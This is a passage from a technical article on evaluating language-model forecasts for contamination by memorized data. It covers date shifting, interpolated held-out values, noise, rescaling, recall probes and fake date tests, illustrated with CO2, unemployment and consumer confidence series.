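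| | True times | Relative times | No times | Wrong times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 52% | 40% | 12% | 32% |
| Matched a remembered date to a listed time | 46% | 16% | not possible | 42% |
| Ordered the events by remembered dates | 0% | 11% | 47% | 1% |
| Matched the tone of a story to the scores | 29% | 57% | 0% | 35% |

The 12% is lower than the 25% expected from guessing because many runs never chose an option. Even without the times, the model relied on remembered dates in almost half of its runs, which matters more for a forecasting test than its score. It recognised the events from the summaries, so removing the times had blocked only one way of using its memory. Another model, Sonnet-5, got 43% right without any times, probably because it remembered the events, according to Huang and colleagues.

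The fall from 52% to 12% is therefore a poor measure of recall, because the task also needed the times for legitimate reasons. Forecasting tests have the same problem. A forecast may get worse without dates because the model can no longer recall the answer, or because the prompt no longer indicates the season. Keeping the names of the months in both versions of the prompt reduces this ambiguity.

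### Recognising the period from the values

The main objection to shifting or removing dates is that a model may be able to infer the dates from the values. In the CO2 example, the 18 undated values have two peaks, 426.7 and 430.2 ppm, twelve months apart. A model that has memorized the yearly peaks to within 1 ppm can identify these as May 2024 and May 2025, work out that the question is about September 2025, and recall the figure.

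A series without a steady trend is not necessarily safer. US unemployment usually changes by −0.1, 0 or +0.1 points from one month to the next. An 18-month window contains 17 changes, so these three values allow 3¹⁷, or about 129 million, patterns. The official monthly record goes back to 1948 and contains fewer than a thousand such windows. The three changes are not equally likely, but there are so many more patterns than windows that nearly every window must be unique. A model may still not be able to find a window in its memory from the numbers alone, which is probably harder than stating the value for a given month.

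In a study of the University of Michigan's monthly index of US consumer confidence, *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation*, Lin, Yin and colleagues (2026) measured how well a model can date undated inputs. Given a calendar date, the language model gpt-6-luna output the index with a root mean squared error of only 0.09 points for the months from July 2014 to December 2025. Their forecasting system, ConsumerSim, therefore shows the model neither dates nor past values of the index.

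ConsumerSim uses the model to play the members of about 1,750 households. For each household, the model compares two undated descriptions of the economy, 30 days apart and in random order, and judges which is better for the household's finances and for business. ConsumerSim turns these judgments into a predicted change and adds it to the previous month's published index.

The descriptions were easy to date. For each of 147 months, Lin and colleagues showed gpt-6-luna the description and asked three times which month it came from. The model named the exact month in 81% of the queries and came within one month in 99% of the months. The only two months it missed by more than a month were August and September 2026, probably because its training data ended earlier. When they asked for the index, its answers were within 2.2 points on average.

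These inputs contained many more clues than a table of values, including up to 15 front-page news stories, the name of the president's administration, share and petrol prices, and from 2020 the number of Covid-19 cases. The 81% therefore shows that removing the dates is not enough when the prompt also describes events at the time, but it does not estimate how often a model would recognise a single series. Similarly, GPT-4o could often name the company in a financial statement after researchers had masked every name and number.

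### Testing whether the memory drove the forecasts

A model may recognise the period and still not use what it remembers. Lin and colleagues ran two tests of this. The first looks for the errors in the model's memory. If gpt-6-luna remembers the index for some month as three points too high, and its forecasts draw on that memory, then the forecast for that month should tend to be too high as well. They fitted the equation

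predicted change = *a* + *b* × actual change + *c* × recall error

over the months. A forecaster that copied its memory would have a *c* of about 1, and one that ignored it would have a *c* of about 0. They found −0.13, with a standard error of 0.12. The 95% interval runs from about −0.37 to 0.11, so at most about a tenth of a recall error seems to have passed into the forecast. They found no trace of recall errors either when the model forecast the index directly, without simulated households.

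This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but the test cannot detect reliance on accurate memories. When the model remembers correctly, there is no error to detect, so a forecast based on that memory looks the same as a skilful one, and the equation would attribute it to *b*. If the model relied on its memory only when the memory was accurate, *c* would stay near zero. Random noise in the measured recall errors would also push *c* towards zero.

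The second test compares months the model could recall with months it could not. Lin and colleagues counted a month as recalled if the model's estimate of the index from the undated description was within one point of the official value. They calculated how much lower ConsumerSim's root mean squared error was than the persistence forecast's. A negative number in the table means that persistence did better.

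| Size of the month's change | Gain in recalled months | Gain in other months |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest third | −0.31 | −1.17 |
| Middle third | −0.29 | 0.15 |
| Largest third | 0.17 | 1.63 |
| All months | −0.03 | 0.88 |

ConsumerSim had no advantage in the months that the model recalled, where the advantage should have been largest if it came from memory. Its advantage came almost entirely from large changes in months that the model had not recalled. Dividing the months by size of change matters because large changes were more common among the months it had not recalled, and persistence does badly when changes are large.

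The weakness of this comparison is its definition of recall. The model could usually name the month, and given a date it could state the index almost exactly, so in many of the "other" months it could probably have reached the right figure by doing one and then the other. It might also have remembered that confidence collapsed in the spring of 2020 without remembering any value of the index, and such a memory would help most when the change was large.

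A comparison of the errors is at least as persuasive. When asked directly for the index, the model was off by 2.2 points on average. ConsumerSim's forecasts were off by 2.9 points, the persistence forecast by 3.3 and the model's own direct forecasts by 3.5. The model would have forecast better by outputting the values it could recall. Lopez-Lira and colleagues found a similar gap between recall and forecasting with GPT-4o. Another model, or another wording of the question, might still produce forecasts that draw on memory.

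Lin and colleagues also tested ConsumerSim on events after the model's training data ended. They surveyed 1,034 US adults three times between September and November 2026, and used the first round of answers and the public news before each later round to predict how answers would change. For 14 pairs of groups, such as people with and without shares, they compared the predicted and actual changes in the confidence gap between the two groups. The correlation was 0.93, or 0.77 without the three pairs defined by political party. Recall cannot explain this result, so the method has some forecasting skill. But the survey measured differences between groups, not the national index, and it cannot show how much of the accuracy since 2014 came from memory.

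### What false dates cost

Shifted dates can make a forecast worse by misleading the model. US unemployment rose by about ten percentage points in April 2020. If a 28-year shift moves that rise to April 1992, the data contradict what the model knows about 1992. It may treat the rise as a mistake, or expect the slow recovery of the early 1990s. Holidays cause smaller conflicts. The United States made 19 June a federal holiday in 2021, so shifting daily data from 2023 to 1995 would put a holiday dip on 19 June 1995, an ordinary working day.

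A model may not detect that the dates are wrong. When Huang and colleagues attached times to the wrong events, GLM-5.3-Flash detected the problem in about a third of its runs on the news task and 1% on the basketball task. On the news task, it mostly kept using the times as before, and its accuracy fell from 52% to 32%. So a model that does worse with shifted dates may have been unable to recall the answer, or may have relied on a false date. An evaluator can limit the second effect by avoiding windows around major events and by also running the test with relative dates, which contain no false dates.

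A prompt may also contain a date that the evaluator didn't write, because many models come with a template that inserts the current date into the system prompt, the hidden text before the user's question. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) measured the effect of this date on six open-weight models, using tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and following instructions. Changing the date to another between 2024 and 2026 switched a median of 6.6% of the answers between right and wrong. Moving it by a single day switched 4.3%. Overall accuracy changed by only about two percentage points, because most of the switches cancelled out.

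Zahran and colleagues also searched for the most disruptive dates from any year. Some lowered the accuracy of the two Llama models by up to 36.5 percentage points, mostly because the models began refusing to answer. The largest loss came from a date in the year 3846. However, odd dates are usually harmless, and 1 January 1970 had no more effect than a random recent date.

None of these tests involved forecasting, and the dates were in the system prompt rather than in a table of data. Still, a hidden date matters when the evaluator changes the visible ones. If the system prompt gives a day in December 2026 and the shifted data run to 2053, the model can infer that the data are not real, which is a reason to shift backwards. With relative dates, the model may assume that the last value is from the current month. If the evaluator runs the true dates on Monday and the shifted dates on Tuesday,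 some answers may differ only because the day changed. Zahran and colleagues found that none of eleven widely used evaluation tools fixes the system prompt's date by default. They recommend setting it explicitly, logging it and reporting it with the results. With the date and everything else fixed, repeated runs gave identical output.

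## Interpolating the held-out value

Changing the dates in a prompt does not change the correct answer, which is still a figure in a public table. The evaluator can also change the answer by choosing a target date between two monthly records and interpolating a value that the table does not contain.

### The calculation

Let *y*₁ and *y*₂ be the records on either side of the target date *t*, and *t*₁ and *t*₂ their dates. Linear interpolation draws a straight line between the two records and reads off its height at *t*:

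*w* = (*t* − *t*₁) / (*t*₂ − *t*₁)

*y*\* = (1 − *w*) × *y*₁ + *w* × *y*₂

Here *w* is the fraction of the interval that has elapsed, and *y*\* is the held-out value.

In the CO2 example, suppose the model still gets the records up to June 2025, but the target date is now 2 September. The neighbouring records are 425.2 ppm for August and 424.1 ppm for September. The middle of August is noon on the 16th, and the middle of September is the midnight at which the 16th begins, 30.5 days later. Noon on 2 September comes 17 days after the first of these, so *w* = 17/30.5 = 0.557, and

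*y*\* = 0.443 × 425.2 + 0.557 × 424.1 = 424.59 ppm.

Both records should come from the same source. Scripps measured an average of 432.0 ppm for May 2026, while NOAA measured 432.3 ppm, according to UC San Diego's *Annual Carbon Dioxide Peak Reaches 432 Parts per Million* (2026). This 0.3 ppm gap is larger than the error linear interpolation usually introduces.

### Where in the month a record belongs

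NOAA places each monthly average at the middle of the month. If CO2 falls steadily through a month, the average equals the midpoint value because the higher values before it offset the lower values after it. Missing days could move the average away from the midpoint value. DataHub's *co2 ppm*, a repackaged copy of the NOAA record, explains that when the gaps are concentrated early or late in a month, NOAA uses the average seasonal cycle to correct the monthly figure to mid-month.

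Data files often label a month by its first day, which is easy to mistake for the date of the value. Placing the September value at 1 September and the October value at 1 October gives 424.1 ppm for 2 September instead of 424.59. This error of 0.5 ppm is larger than the Met Office's average miss for 2025. Between July and August, when CO2 fell by 2.4 ppm, the error would be about 1.2 ppm.

Mid-month is the wrong date for some series. The US unemployment rate covers the week containing the 12th, and a month-end share price is from the last trading day.

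### Curves instead of straight lines

Joining the monthly records with straight lines creates abrupt changes of direction in the middle of each month that real CO2 levels do not have. A cubic spline avoids these corners by joining cubic curves whose slope and curvature match at each record. The effect is easy to calculate for 2 September because the four records from July to October happen to lie on a single parabola, with monthly changes of −2.4, −1.1 and +0.2 ppm, each 1.3 more than the last. The parabola gives 424.43 ppm, 0.16 less than the straight line, and a spline through the whole year gives nearly the same value.

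Neither the straight lines nor the spline average to the published monthly figures. Over a month, the straight lines average to one-eighth of the previous month's figure, plus three-quarters of the month's own, plus one-eighth of the next month's. For September that gives 424.26 ppm, but the published figure is 424.1 ppm. A mean-preserving method also requires the curve to average to the published figure in every month. Around September this lowers the parabola by 0.05 ppm, giving 424.37 ppm for the target date.

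The Denton method, which statistical agencies use to split annual national accounts into quarters, applies the same condition to a whole series. In its simplest form, it finds the daily values *x* that make the sum of squared day-to-day changes,

Σ (*x*ₐ − *x*ₐ₋₁)²,

as small as possible while every month averages to its record (*a* numbers the days). If a related daily series exists, the method can instead keep the daily changes as close as possible to the changes in that series. The Chow–Lin method also uses a related series *z*, such as daily CO2 at another station. It assumes that *x* = *βz* + *u*, where *u* is an error that may persist from day to day, and estimates *β* from the monthly averages. It then spreads each month's remaining discrepancy over the days so that the averages match.

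NOAA fills in missing months by removing the average seasonal cycle, interpolating the remaining trend and adding the cycle back. An evaluator could use a smooth seasonal curve to do the same for a single day.

These methods give more realistic values than a straight line, but they are harder to reproduce and to explain to a model. They offer little extra protection against recall, because a model that remembers the records and draws a straight line between them would be only about 0.2 ppm off. The straight line is a reasonable choice if the evaluator knows how large its error can be.

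### The error of the straight line

Suppose the true curve is *f*(*t*) and the records give its exact values at *t*₁ and *t*₂, a distance *h* apart. A standard result in numerical analysis gives the gap between the curve and the line as

*f*(*t*) − *y*\* = −½ × *f*″(*s*) × (*t* − *t*₁)(*t*₂ − *t*)

for some date *s* between the two records, where *f*″ is the second derivative, the rate at which the slope changes. The product of the two distances is largest halfway between the records, where it equals *h*²/4. The error is therefore at most *h*²/8 times the largest second derivative in the interval.

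For a yearly wave *A* sin(2π*t*), with *t* in years, the second derivative is at most 4π²*A*. With monthly records, *h* is 1/12 of a year, and the bound is

(1/12)² × 4π²*A* / 8 = 0.034*A*,

or 3.4% of the amplitude. A steady upward trend adds nothing, because a straight line follows it exactly. CO2 fell by 6.1 ppm from its monthly peak to its monthly low in 2025, so its amplitude is about 3 ppm and the bound about 0.1 ppm.

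The real seasonal cycle turns more sharply than a sine wave. The curve in the Scripps CO2 Program's *Mauna Loa Record* combines a stiff spline with four waves, which repeat one, two, three and four times a year. Faster waves are harder to interpolate. The maximum error is 13% of the amplitude for a wave that repeats twice a year and 50% for one that repeats four times. The faster waves are much smaller than the yearly one, but they raise the error near the September low from 0.1 to 0.16 ppm. The error near the May peak is about 0.2 ppm. Because the records are monthly averages rather than exact mid-month values, the maximum error rises by another third, from *h*²/8 to *h*²/6 times the second derivative.

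This error is small compared with the uncertainty of a real forecast. Betts and colleagues give a margin of ±0.6 ppm even for the 2026 annual average. But the interpolated value is consistently too low around the yearly peak and too high around the yearly low. A model that predicted the true CO2 level for 2 September perfectly would be scored as 0.16 to 0.2 ppm off. The prompt should therefore explain that the answer is a straight-line value between two mid-month averages. This also gives a model that has memorized the records the calculation it needs, but it could probably have inferred that anyway.

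The bound is useless for a series that jumps. US unemployment rose by about ten percentage points between the March and April surveys of 2020, and interpolation spreads that rise evenly over the month between them. It therefore puts the rate at the end of March about halfway between the two survey values, no matter when the layoffs happened. Interpolating across a change in the Federal Reserve's interest rate can also give a rate that the Federal Reserve never set.

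### An easier target than a real reading

Monthly records contain noise, such as the effect of unusual weather on CO2 or of chance in who answers an employment survey. If the noise in each record is independent with variance σ², the noise in the interpolated value has variance

[(1 − *w*)² + *w*²] × σ².

This is all of σ² when the target date coincides with a record and half of it midway between two. If the target date is equally likely to fall anywhere in the interval, both squares average one-third, so the variance averages two-thirds of σ². (If the noise in neighbouring records has a correlation of *ρ*, the average is (2 + *ρ*)/3 instead.)

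No forecaster can predict this noise, so every forecaster does better when there is less of it. If a forecaster's estimate of the underlying level has a typical error of 0.3 ppm, and the noise in the records is also 0.3 ppm, its root mean squared error is √(0.09 + 0.09) = 0.42 ppm on published records but √(0.09 + 0.045) = 0.37 ppm on values midway between them. A score on interpolated values is therefore not comparable with a published score on real monthly records. Baselines such as the persistence forecast need to be scored on the same interpolated values as the model.

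Interpolated values differ even more from real daily readings. NOAA's averages for May and June 2026 were 432.3 and 431.44 ppm. The table compares values interpolated between these two averages with the daily averages that NOAA posted in early June.

| Date in 2026 | Interpolated (ppm) | Daily average (ppm) | Difference (ppm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 May | 431.88 | 431.56 | −0.32 |
| 1 June | 431.85 | unavailable | |
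| 2 June | 431.82 | 432.08 | +0.26 |
| 3 June | 431.79 | 432.32 | +0.53 |
| 4 June | 431.76 | 432.08 | +0.32 |

The interpolated value falls by 0.03 ppm a day, while the daily average rose by 0.76 ppm in three days. The straight line tends to run low near the May peak, which may explain some of the positive differences but not the change of sign. A model that does well on the second column has forecast a smoothed level, but it may still be unable to forecast the CO2 reading for a given day or give a realistic range for it.

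### Recall followed by arithmetic

Suppose a model remembers the two neighbouring records with errors *e*₁ and *e*₂, and interpolates between them. The error of its answer is

*e* = (1 − *w*) × *e*₁ + *w* × *e*₂.

The error in the interpolated value is a weighted average of the errors in the two monthly values, so it is never larger than the larger of them. If the two errors have opposite signs, they partly cancel. For example, a model that has memorized 425.0 ppm for August and 424.4 ppm for September is off by −0.2 and +0.3 ppm, but interpolating between those values gives an answer for 2 September that is off by only 0.08 ppm.

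Interpolation makes a model that remembers both records answer slightly more accurately. If its recall errors are independent, they shrink in the same way as independent noise, so the mean squared error of its answer falls by a third on average.

Some models remember records well enough to interpolate between them accurately. Lopez-Lira and colleagues found that GPT-4o's average error for pre-cutoff US unemployment was 0.03 percentage points. If it interpolated between such answers, its average error would be no larger than about 0.03. Lin and colleagues found that gpt-6-luna could give the US consumer confidence index for a stated month with an error of 0.09 points, compared with 3.3 for the persistence forecast. Interpolating between two such months would keep nearly all of that advantage.

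The model has to identify the two months, recall both figures and combine them. The arithmetic is easy for any model that can reason before it answers. It is less certain that a model takes these steps when asked for a forecast, since GPT-4o often failed to use share prices it could state when asked directly.

Interpolation works best against a model that just repeats a published figure. If the model answers 424.1 for 2 September because that is the published value for September, it is 0.5 ppm off. The error is often smaller, though. A random date is on average a quarter of a month from the nearer published value, so the model misses by about a quarter of one month's change. CO2 changed by an average of 1.2 ppm from month to month in 2025, so the average miss is about 0.3 ppm. That is smaller than the error in the Met Office's genuine forecasts, which missed the monthly values by 0.4 ppm.

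On some dates there is no penalty. From 15 to 23 September 2025, the interpolated CO2 value rounds to 424.1 ppm, the published September figure. If the unemployment rate is the same in two consecutive months, every interpolated value between them equals that rate. An evaluator can require *w* to lie between 0.25 and 0.75, which raises the average penalty from 0.25 to 0.375 of a month's change. Requiring the two records to differ also helps, but the results then apply only to months in which the series changed.

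The real value for the target date may be public too. NOAA publishes text files of daily and weekly averages on the same page as the monthly record. A model that had memorised the daily average for 2 June 2026 would be within 0.26 ppm of the interpolated value without calculating anything. Fewer websites probably reproduce the daily figures than the monthly ones, but an evaluator should check what else is available before claiming that nobody has published the answer. For a month with no measurements, NOAA publishes its own interpolated value.

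### Keeping the answer out of the prompt

If the prompt includes the August and September records, a model can calculate the value for 2 September exactly, so the task becomes gap-filling instead of forecasting. This can easily happen when the evaluator randomly selects both the records to show and the target dates from the same period.

Showing only the earlier neighbour also reveals part of the answer. If the prompt ends with August, the first term of the formula, 0.443 × 425.2, is known, and the model has to forecast only the September record. Any error in that forecast is multiplied by 0.557 in the interpolated value. The persistence forecast, for example, would miss the September record by 1.1 ppm but the interpolated value by only 0.6 ppm. The last record in the prompt should therefore come before both neighbours of the target date. For 2 September, a prompt that ends in June or July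 meets this condition.

Another leak occurs if the evaluator also interpolates the values in the prompt, perhaps to show readings for irregular dates. Suppose the evaluator intends June 2025 to be the last month shown, but includes interpolated values for 20 and 30 June. These values, 429.22 and 428.60 ppm, lie on the line between the June and July records, which falls by 0.062 ppm a day. Extending the line 16 days from 30 June to the middle of July gives 427.6 ppm, the July record. The model could therefore use the two values to calculate one it was not supposed to see. The evaluator can prevent this by interpolating input values only up to the middle of the last month shown.

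Splines and mean-preserving methods can leak more widely, because the value for one day may depend on records from many months later. Seasonally corrected data has the same problem. NOAA corrects each month using an average of seven yearly cycles centred on it, so most corrected values depend on measurements taken up to about three and a half years later. To be safe, the evaluator should cut the series at the forecast origin before processing the inputs, and use the full series only to compute the held-out value.

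Forecasting studies more often interpolate the inputs than the answers. Gruver and colleagues removed some values from their data, filled the gaps by linear interpolation, and compared LLaMA-2's forecasts with those of conventional methods to test how well each handled missing data. Because this procedure doesn't change the answers, remembering them would be just as useful to a model.

### Adding noise

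An evaluator can also make a published figure inexact by adding noise to the held-out value. *Context is Key* (Williams, Ashok and colleagues, 2025), a set of forecasting tasks that combine numbers with text, used noise only as a last resort. Independent noise with mean zero and variance *v* raises every forecaster's expected squared error by *v*, whether the forecast came from the data or from memory.

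For example, a skilled forecaster might have a typical error of 0.5 ppm, while a model that remembers the figure recalls it to within 0.1 ppm. With noise of 0.5 ppm in the held-out value, their errors become √(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.71 ppm and √(0.01 + 0.25) = 0.51 ppm. The model that remembers still has the smaller error, and would with any amount of noise, but the evaluator now needs more questions to detect the difference.

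Noise in the prompt is worse, because it reduces accuracy only for a model that forecasts from the data. A forecast that adds the rise from June 2024 to June 2025 to the September 2024 value uses three values from the prompt, so independent noise of 0.5 ppm in each adds noise of √3 × 0.5 = 0.87 ppm to the forecast. If the typical error was 0.5 ppm without the noise, it rises to √(0.25 + 0.75) = 1.0 ppm. The noise doesn't affect a model that recalls the September 2025 value, as long as the model can still identify the series.

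Noise may also affect a language model in ways that this arithmetic does not predict. *Enhancing Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting in Off-the-Shelf LLMs via Noise Injection* (2025) proposes adding noise to the input to improve forecasts. If noise can help, an evaluator who sees no fall in accuracy after adding it cannot conclude that the model never used its memory.

### Rescaling the values

The evaluator can also multiply every value by the same random factor *c*, and perhaps add a constant *a*:

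*y*′ = *a* + *c* × *y*.

Before scoring, the evaluator undoes the rescaling by subtracting *a* from the forecast and dividing the result by *c*. Linear interpolation gives the same value whether it is done before or after rescaling, so the two methods can be combined.

With *c* = 1.2 and no constant, the June 2025 value of 429.5 ppm becomes 515.4 and the September value of 424.1 becomes 508.9. A model that answers 424.1 from memory is about 71 ppm too low once the error is converted back to the original units. A forecaster who only continues the pattern in the numbers is as accurate as before. Adding noise instead would make both less accurate.

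The protection lasts until the model works out the scale. If it remembers June 2025 as 429.5 and sees 515.4, it can divide to get the factor of 1.2, then multiply the September figure it remembers by 1.2. If a constant is also added, it needs two remembered values. A model that reasons before it answers could do either calculation easily, especially if the prompt contains the true dates and the name of the series. In that case the model could also infer that the data were altered, because a CO2 level of 515 ppm in 2025 is impossible.

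Removing the name and the dates makes the scale harder to find but doesn't change the shape of the series. From April to May 2025, CO2 rose by 1.0 ppm, and from May to June it fell by 0.7 ppm. The ratio of the second change to the first is −0.7 for any choice of *a* and *c*. A model that recognises a sequence of such ratios can identify the period, as it might from undated values.

A model with no memory of the series may still be able to work out the factor, because the original values were rounded. Unemployment rates are given in tenths of a point. If the evaluator multiplies 4.1, 4.2 and 4.0 by 1.37, the results are 5.617, 5.754 and 5.480, and every difference is a multiple of 0.137. A model that guesses the original steps were 0.1 can divide 0.137 by 0.1 to get the factor. Rounding the rescaled values to one decimal hides this pattern but adds a small error to the data.

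Rescaling suits tests of whether a model can find a pattern in unfamiliar numbers. It is less suitable when the evaluator wants the model to use general knowledge, because much of that knowledge depends on the original scale. For example, the fact that unemployment seldom falls below 3% doesn't help with a rescaled series, and it can mislead the model if the prompt doesn't mention the rescaling.

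### Published tests of the combined design

Very few, if any, published evaluations seem to combine random dates with held-out values interpolated from monthly records. The closest is the Mauna Loa experiment by Biggs and Willis, which uses random dates but no interpolated answers.

Its prompt names the observatory, gives the true dates and states that all values lie between 405 and 430 ppm. The last of its 20 weekly averages is for 13 June 2021. Qwen3.6-27B reasons about the series once, then gives a value for each of 64 dates spread evenly from January 2019 to November 2023. In the version that treats the dates separately, Biggs and Willis computed the probability that the model assigned to each answer from 405.0 to 430.0 ppm in steps of 0.1.

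Half of the 64 dates fall inside the period the prompt covers, so for those the model is filling gaps rather than forecasting. The reported average error of 0.84 ppm covers both these estimates and real forecasts up to two and a half years ahead. The correct answers are published weekly averages, so a model could in principle recall any of them directly.

An evaluator could turn this into a test of the combined design with a few changes. They would have to drop the 32 questions about dates within the shown period and any about 11 July 2021, the first later date. That date lies between the mid-June and mid-July records, and the prompt already contains a weekly average from the middle of June. The next date, 8 August, is the first for which both neighbouring monthly records cover only days after the last week shown.

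## Checking whether memory still helps

Random dates and interpolated values make recall harder but cannot rule it out. The evaluator can check for recall by running further tests on the same model. The weakest tests show only that the model may know the series, while stronger ones show whether its forecasts depend on that knowledge.

### Low error alone

A very small error can reveal recall if the series is hard to predict. In *Elephants Never Forget* (2024), Bordt, Nori and colleagues gave GPT-4 the previous 20 days of the NASDAQ, a US share index, and had it predict the next day's value. Its average error was 0.07% in 2020 and 1.30% in 2022, after its training cutoff. The 2022 error was slightly larger than the persistence forecast's.

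Many other series, such as CO2, are smooth or strongly seasonal, and a good forecaster can predict them closely without having seen the answers. *TSFMAudit* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested how well low error indicates contamination. The study covered six models built specifically to forecast series, and used the developers' documentation to label which of 137 datasets each model had trained on. Error alone scored 0.04 as a detection method, on a coefficient where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

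The paper's own method trains the model a little further on the dataset. A model that has already seen the data should improve quickly while its internal parameters barely change. This can also happen when the dataset is easy, so the method compares the model with four reference methods that had no earlier training on series. It scored 0.13, better but still poor, partly because its threshold was set strictly to avoid false accusations. The method also requires access to the model's parameters, which most commercial developers do not give.

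Another indirect check estimates how familiar a text is to a model by averaging the log-probabilities of the text's least likely words. *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) applies this check to the Federal Reserve's policy statements and minutes since 2000. The scores mostly reflected a document's period and type. OLMo-2's training text is searchable, so the researchers could look up which documents it contained. They compared documents of the same type and year, one in the training text and one not. The one in the training text scored higher 54% of the time (an AUC of 0.54), where guessing gives 50%. The search was more useful than the score, as it showed that the last Federal Reserve document it found was from 2 November 2022, a year before the model's stated cutoff.

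### Recall probes

In a recall probe, the evaluator asks the model for the held-out value without showing it any data. If that value is interpolated, the evaluator should also ask for the two neighbouring records. A model may decline to give a CO2 value for 2 September 2025 but still give the monthly averages for August and September.

To interpret the answers, the evaluator needs a null, a forecaster that knows the typical level of the series but not the particular value. A simple measure of recall is

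*R* = 1 − (mean absolute error of the model's answers) / (mean absolute error of the null).

*R* is 1 for perfect recall and 0 for a model no better than the null. If we use GPT-4o's error after its cutoff as the null's error, *R* is 0.88 for US unemployment (1 − 0.03/0.26) but only 0.33 for Japan (1 − 0.06/0.09), although its answers for Japan were nearly as accurate. For the euro area, *R* is negative because the earlier months were harder to guess than the later ones. The null should therefore be tested on the same months as the model. For CO2, it should also include the seasonal cycle and the usual yearly rise. Otherwise, a model that has learned only these patterns would appear to recall the record.

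Arunkumar and colleagues found that random guessing is too low a baseline for yes-or-no questions. They gave models only a quarter between 2000 and 2024 and asked whether the first published figure for US GDP growth was above or below 2%. One small model, whose training text ended in 2011, still had an AUC of about 0.60 on later quarters, although it could not have known the answers. The researchers attribute such scores to general associations with dates and eras. For example, a model that tends to answer "above" for recent-looking dates will do well if growth happened to be stronger in recent years.

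A fairer null came from a family of small models whose training text ends in successive years. Each question went to a model whose training text ended before the outcome. The null's AUC was 0.48. Seven ordinary models scored between 0.66 and 0.83, and six of them were significantly better than the null. These models seem to remember which years had strong growth. Too few years had both strong and weak quarters to tell whether the models also remember individual quarters.

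This null is still imperfect because its models have only about 1.5 billion parameters, and a larger model might beat them through better general knowledge. Also, one family of models scored 0.79 on questions about whether the Federal Reserve had raised or cut interest rates on a given date, even though those models could not have learned the answers. The researchers could not explain the score and drew no conclusion from those questions.

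The choice of null matters less for a very noisy series, such as monthly share-price returns, because general knowledge hardly helps to predict it. In *NumLeak*, Kotawala (2026) gave nine models only a month and asked for the US market's return above the risk-free interest rate. The best models' answers correlated at 0.92 to 0.99 with the true returns, which no one could achieve by guessing. For months after 2025, models gave a usable number only 21% to 57% of the time, but those numbers still correlated at about 0.99 with the true returns. An evaluator should report refusals separately from errors, because counting refusals as wrong answers would hide how good the remaining memory is.

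Memory can also be partly right. Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026), in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, describe a model that recalled that Anna Sawai had won an Emmy but gave the wrong date for the ceremony. They asked four models about 1,300 past events on which people had placed bets. They scored an answer 0 if the outcome was wrong, 0.5 if it was right but the supporting details contained clear errors, and 1 if both were right. For a numerical series, an evaluator could similarly distinguish answers that give the exact value, answers within one typical monthly change of it, and answers that get only the direction of change right.

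Bhaskara and colleagues then compared these scores with how well the models forecast similar events. Compared with partly correct recall, the squared error of a forecast was 0.20 higher if the model had misremembered all ten of the most similar past events, and 0.07 higher if it had no memory of them. Recall can therefore make a forecasting score too low as well as too high. But the comparison shows only a correlation, and they point out that a model may recall and forecast well on the same topics simply because its training covered them well.

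The main limitation of a recall probe is that a model may be able to state a fact when asked but not use it in a forecast, as with GPT-4o and share prices.

### Comparing original and disguised data

If memory helps a model, disguising the data should make its forecasts worse. But a disguise can also make the task harder for other reasons, so the evaluator needs a control: data that the model cannot have memorized, disguised in the same way. The effect of memory is then

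(*E*₂ − *E*₁) for the famous series − (*E*₂ − *E*₁) for the control series,

where *E*₁ is the average error on the original data and *E*₂ the average error on the disguised data. The errors should be relative to those of a persistence forecast, because the series may have different units.

Bordt and colleagues made this comparison on tables of data. The model had to predict one column from the others, such as whether a Titanic passenger survived. In one version, they changed individual digits that did not affect the answer, and masked names and identification numbers. In another, they also renamed the columns, rounded the numbers and no longer told the model which dataset it was. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on five datasets that were public before its training.

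| Dataset | Original | Changed digits | Renamed and rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic passengers | 96% | 82% | 80% |
| Wine types | 96% | 95% | 87% |
| Iris species | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| Incomes (Adult) | 81% | 81% | 79% |
| Diabetes | 74% | 73% | 73% |

Accuracy fell by an average of six percentage points between the first column and the last. On five datasets that were new or not freely available, neither change had a clear effect, so the changes had not made the tasks much harder, and GPT-4 had probably used its memory of the famous datasets. Without the comparison, Bordt and colleagues might have concluded that GPT-4 often beats standard statistical methods. It beat logistic regression, a simple statistical model, on three of the five famous datasets in their original form, but on only one after they were renamed and rounded.

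Results are harder to interpret when the data is altered more heavily. When the researchers replaced the column names with X1, X2 and so on and put all the numbers on a common scale, accuracy also fell on most of the new datasets, including from about 78% to below 60% on a recent income dataset. GPT-4 had relied on knowing what the columns meant, which is legitimate. Accuracy would fall for the same reason if an evaluator rescaled unemployment rates and removed the name of the series, so the model should have similar general knowledge of the control series. Unemployment in a small region might serve as a control for national unemployment.

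The comparison can also miss recall, because it detects only recall that the disguise blocks. If the model recognises the series in both versions, the results will not differ, even if every forecast comes from memory.

### Changing only the stated date

A fake date test gives a model the same figures with two different dates. *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) applied it to forecasts of US interest rates, inflation and GDP growth. One prompt gave the date as 15 May 2005, with an interest rate of 3.0%, growth of 3.6% and inflation of 3.5%, and asked for the interest rate a year later. The other gave the same figures with the date 15 February 2030. Both included an instruction to use no knowledge from after 15 May 2002 apart from the figures in the prompt. If the model follows that instruction, the change of date should not affect its forecast, because both dates are after the 2002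 cutoff.

They repeated this for 80 dates from 2005 to 2025, drawing 100 forecasts for each prompt. To compare the two sets of forecasts, they used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

*K* = max |*F*₁(*x*) − *F*₂(*x*)|,

where *F*₁(*x*) and *F*₂(*x*) are the shares of forecasts at or below *x* with the real and the fake date. They then shuffled the forecasts between the two sets 10,000 times to see how often chance alone would produce as large a gap. With 80 dates, some differences would look significant by luck, so they multiplied the smallest p-value by 80. A model fails if the result is still below the usual significance level.

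All three models tested, Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1, failed for all three variables, with corrected p-values of at most 0.008. The differences were largest around the 2007–2009 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic. For example, the figures for November 2008 showed weak growth and high inflation. With the real date, the models mostly treated these figures as the start of a recession and gave lower forecasts. With the fake date, they put more emphasis on inflation.

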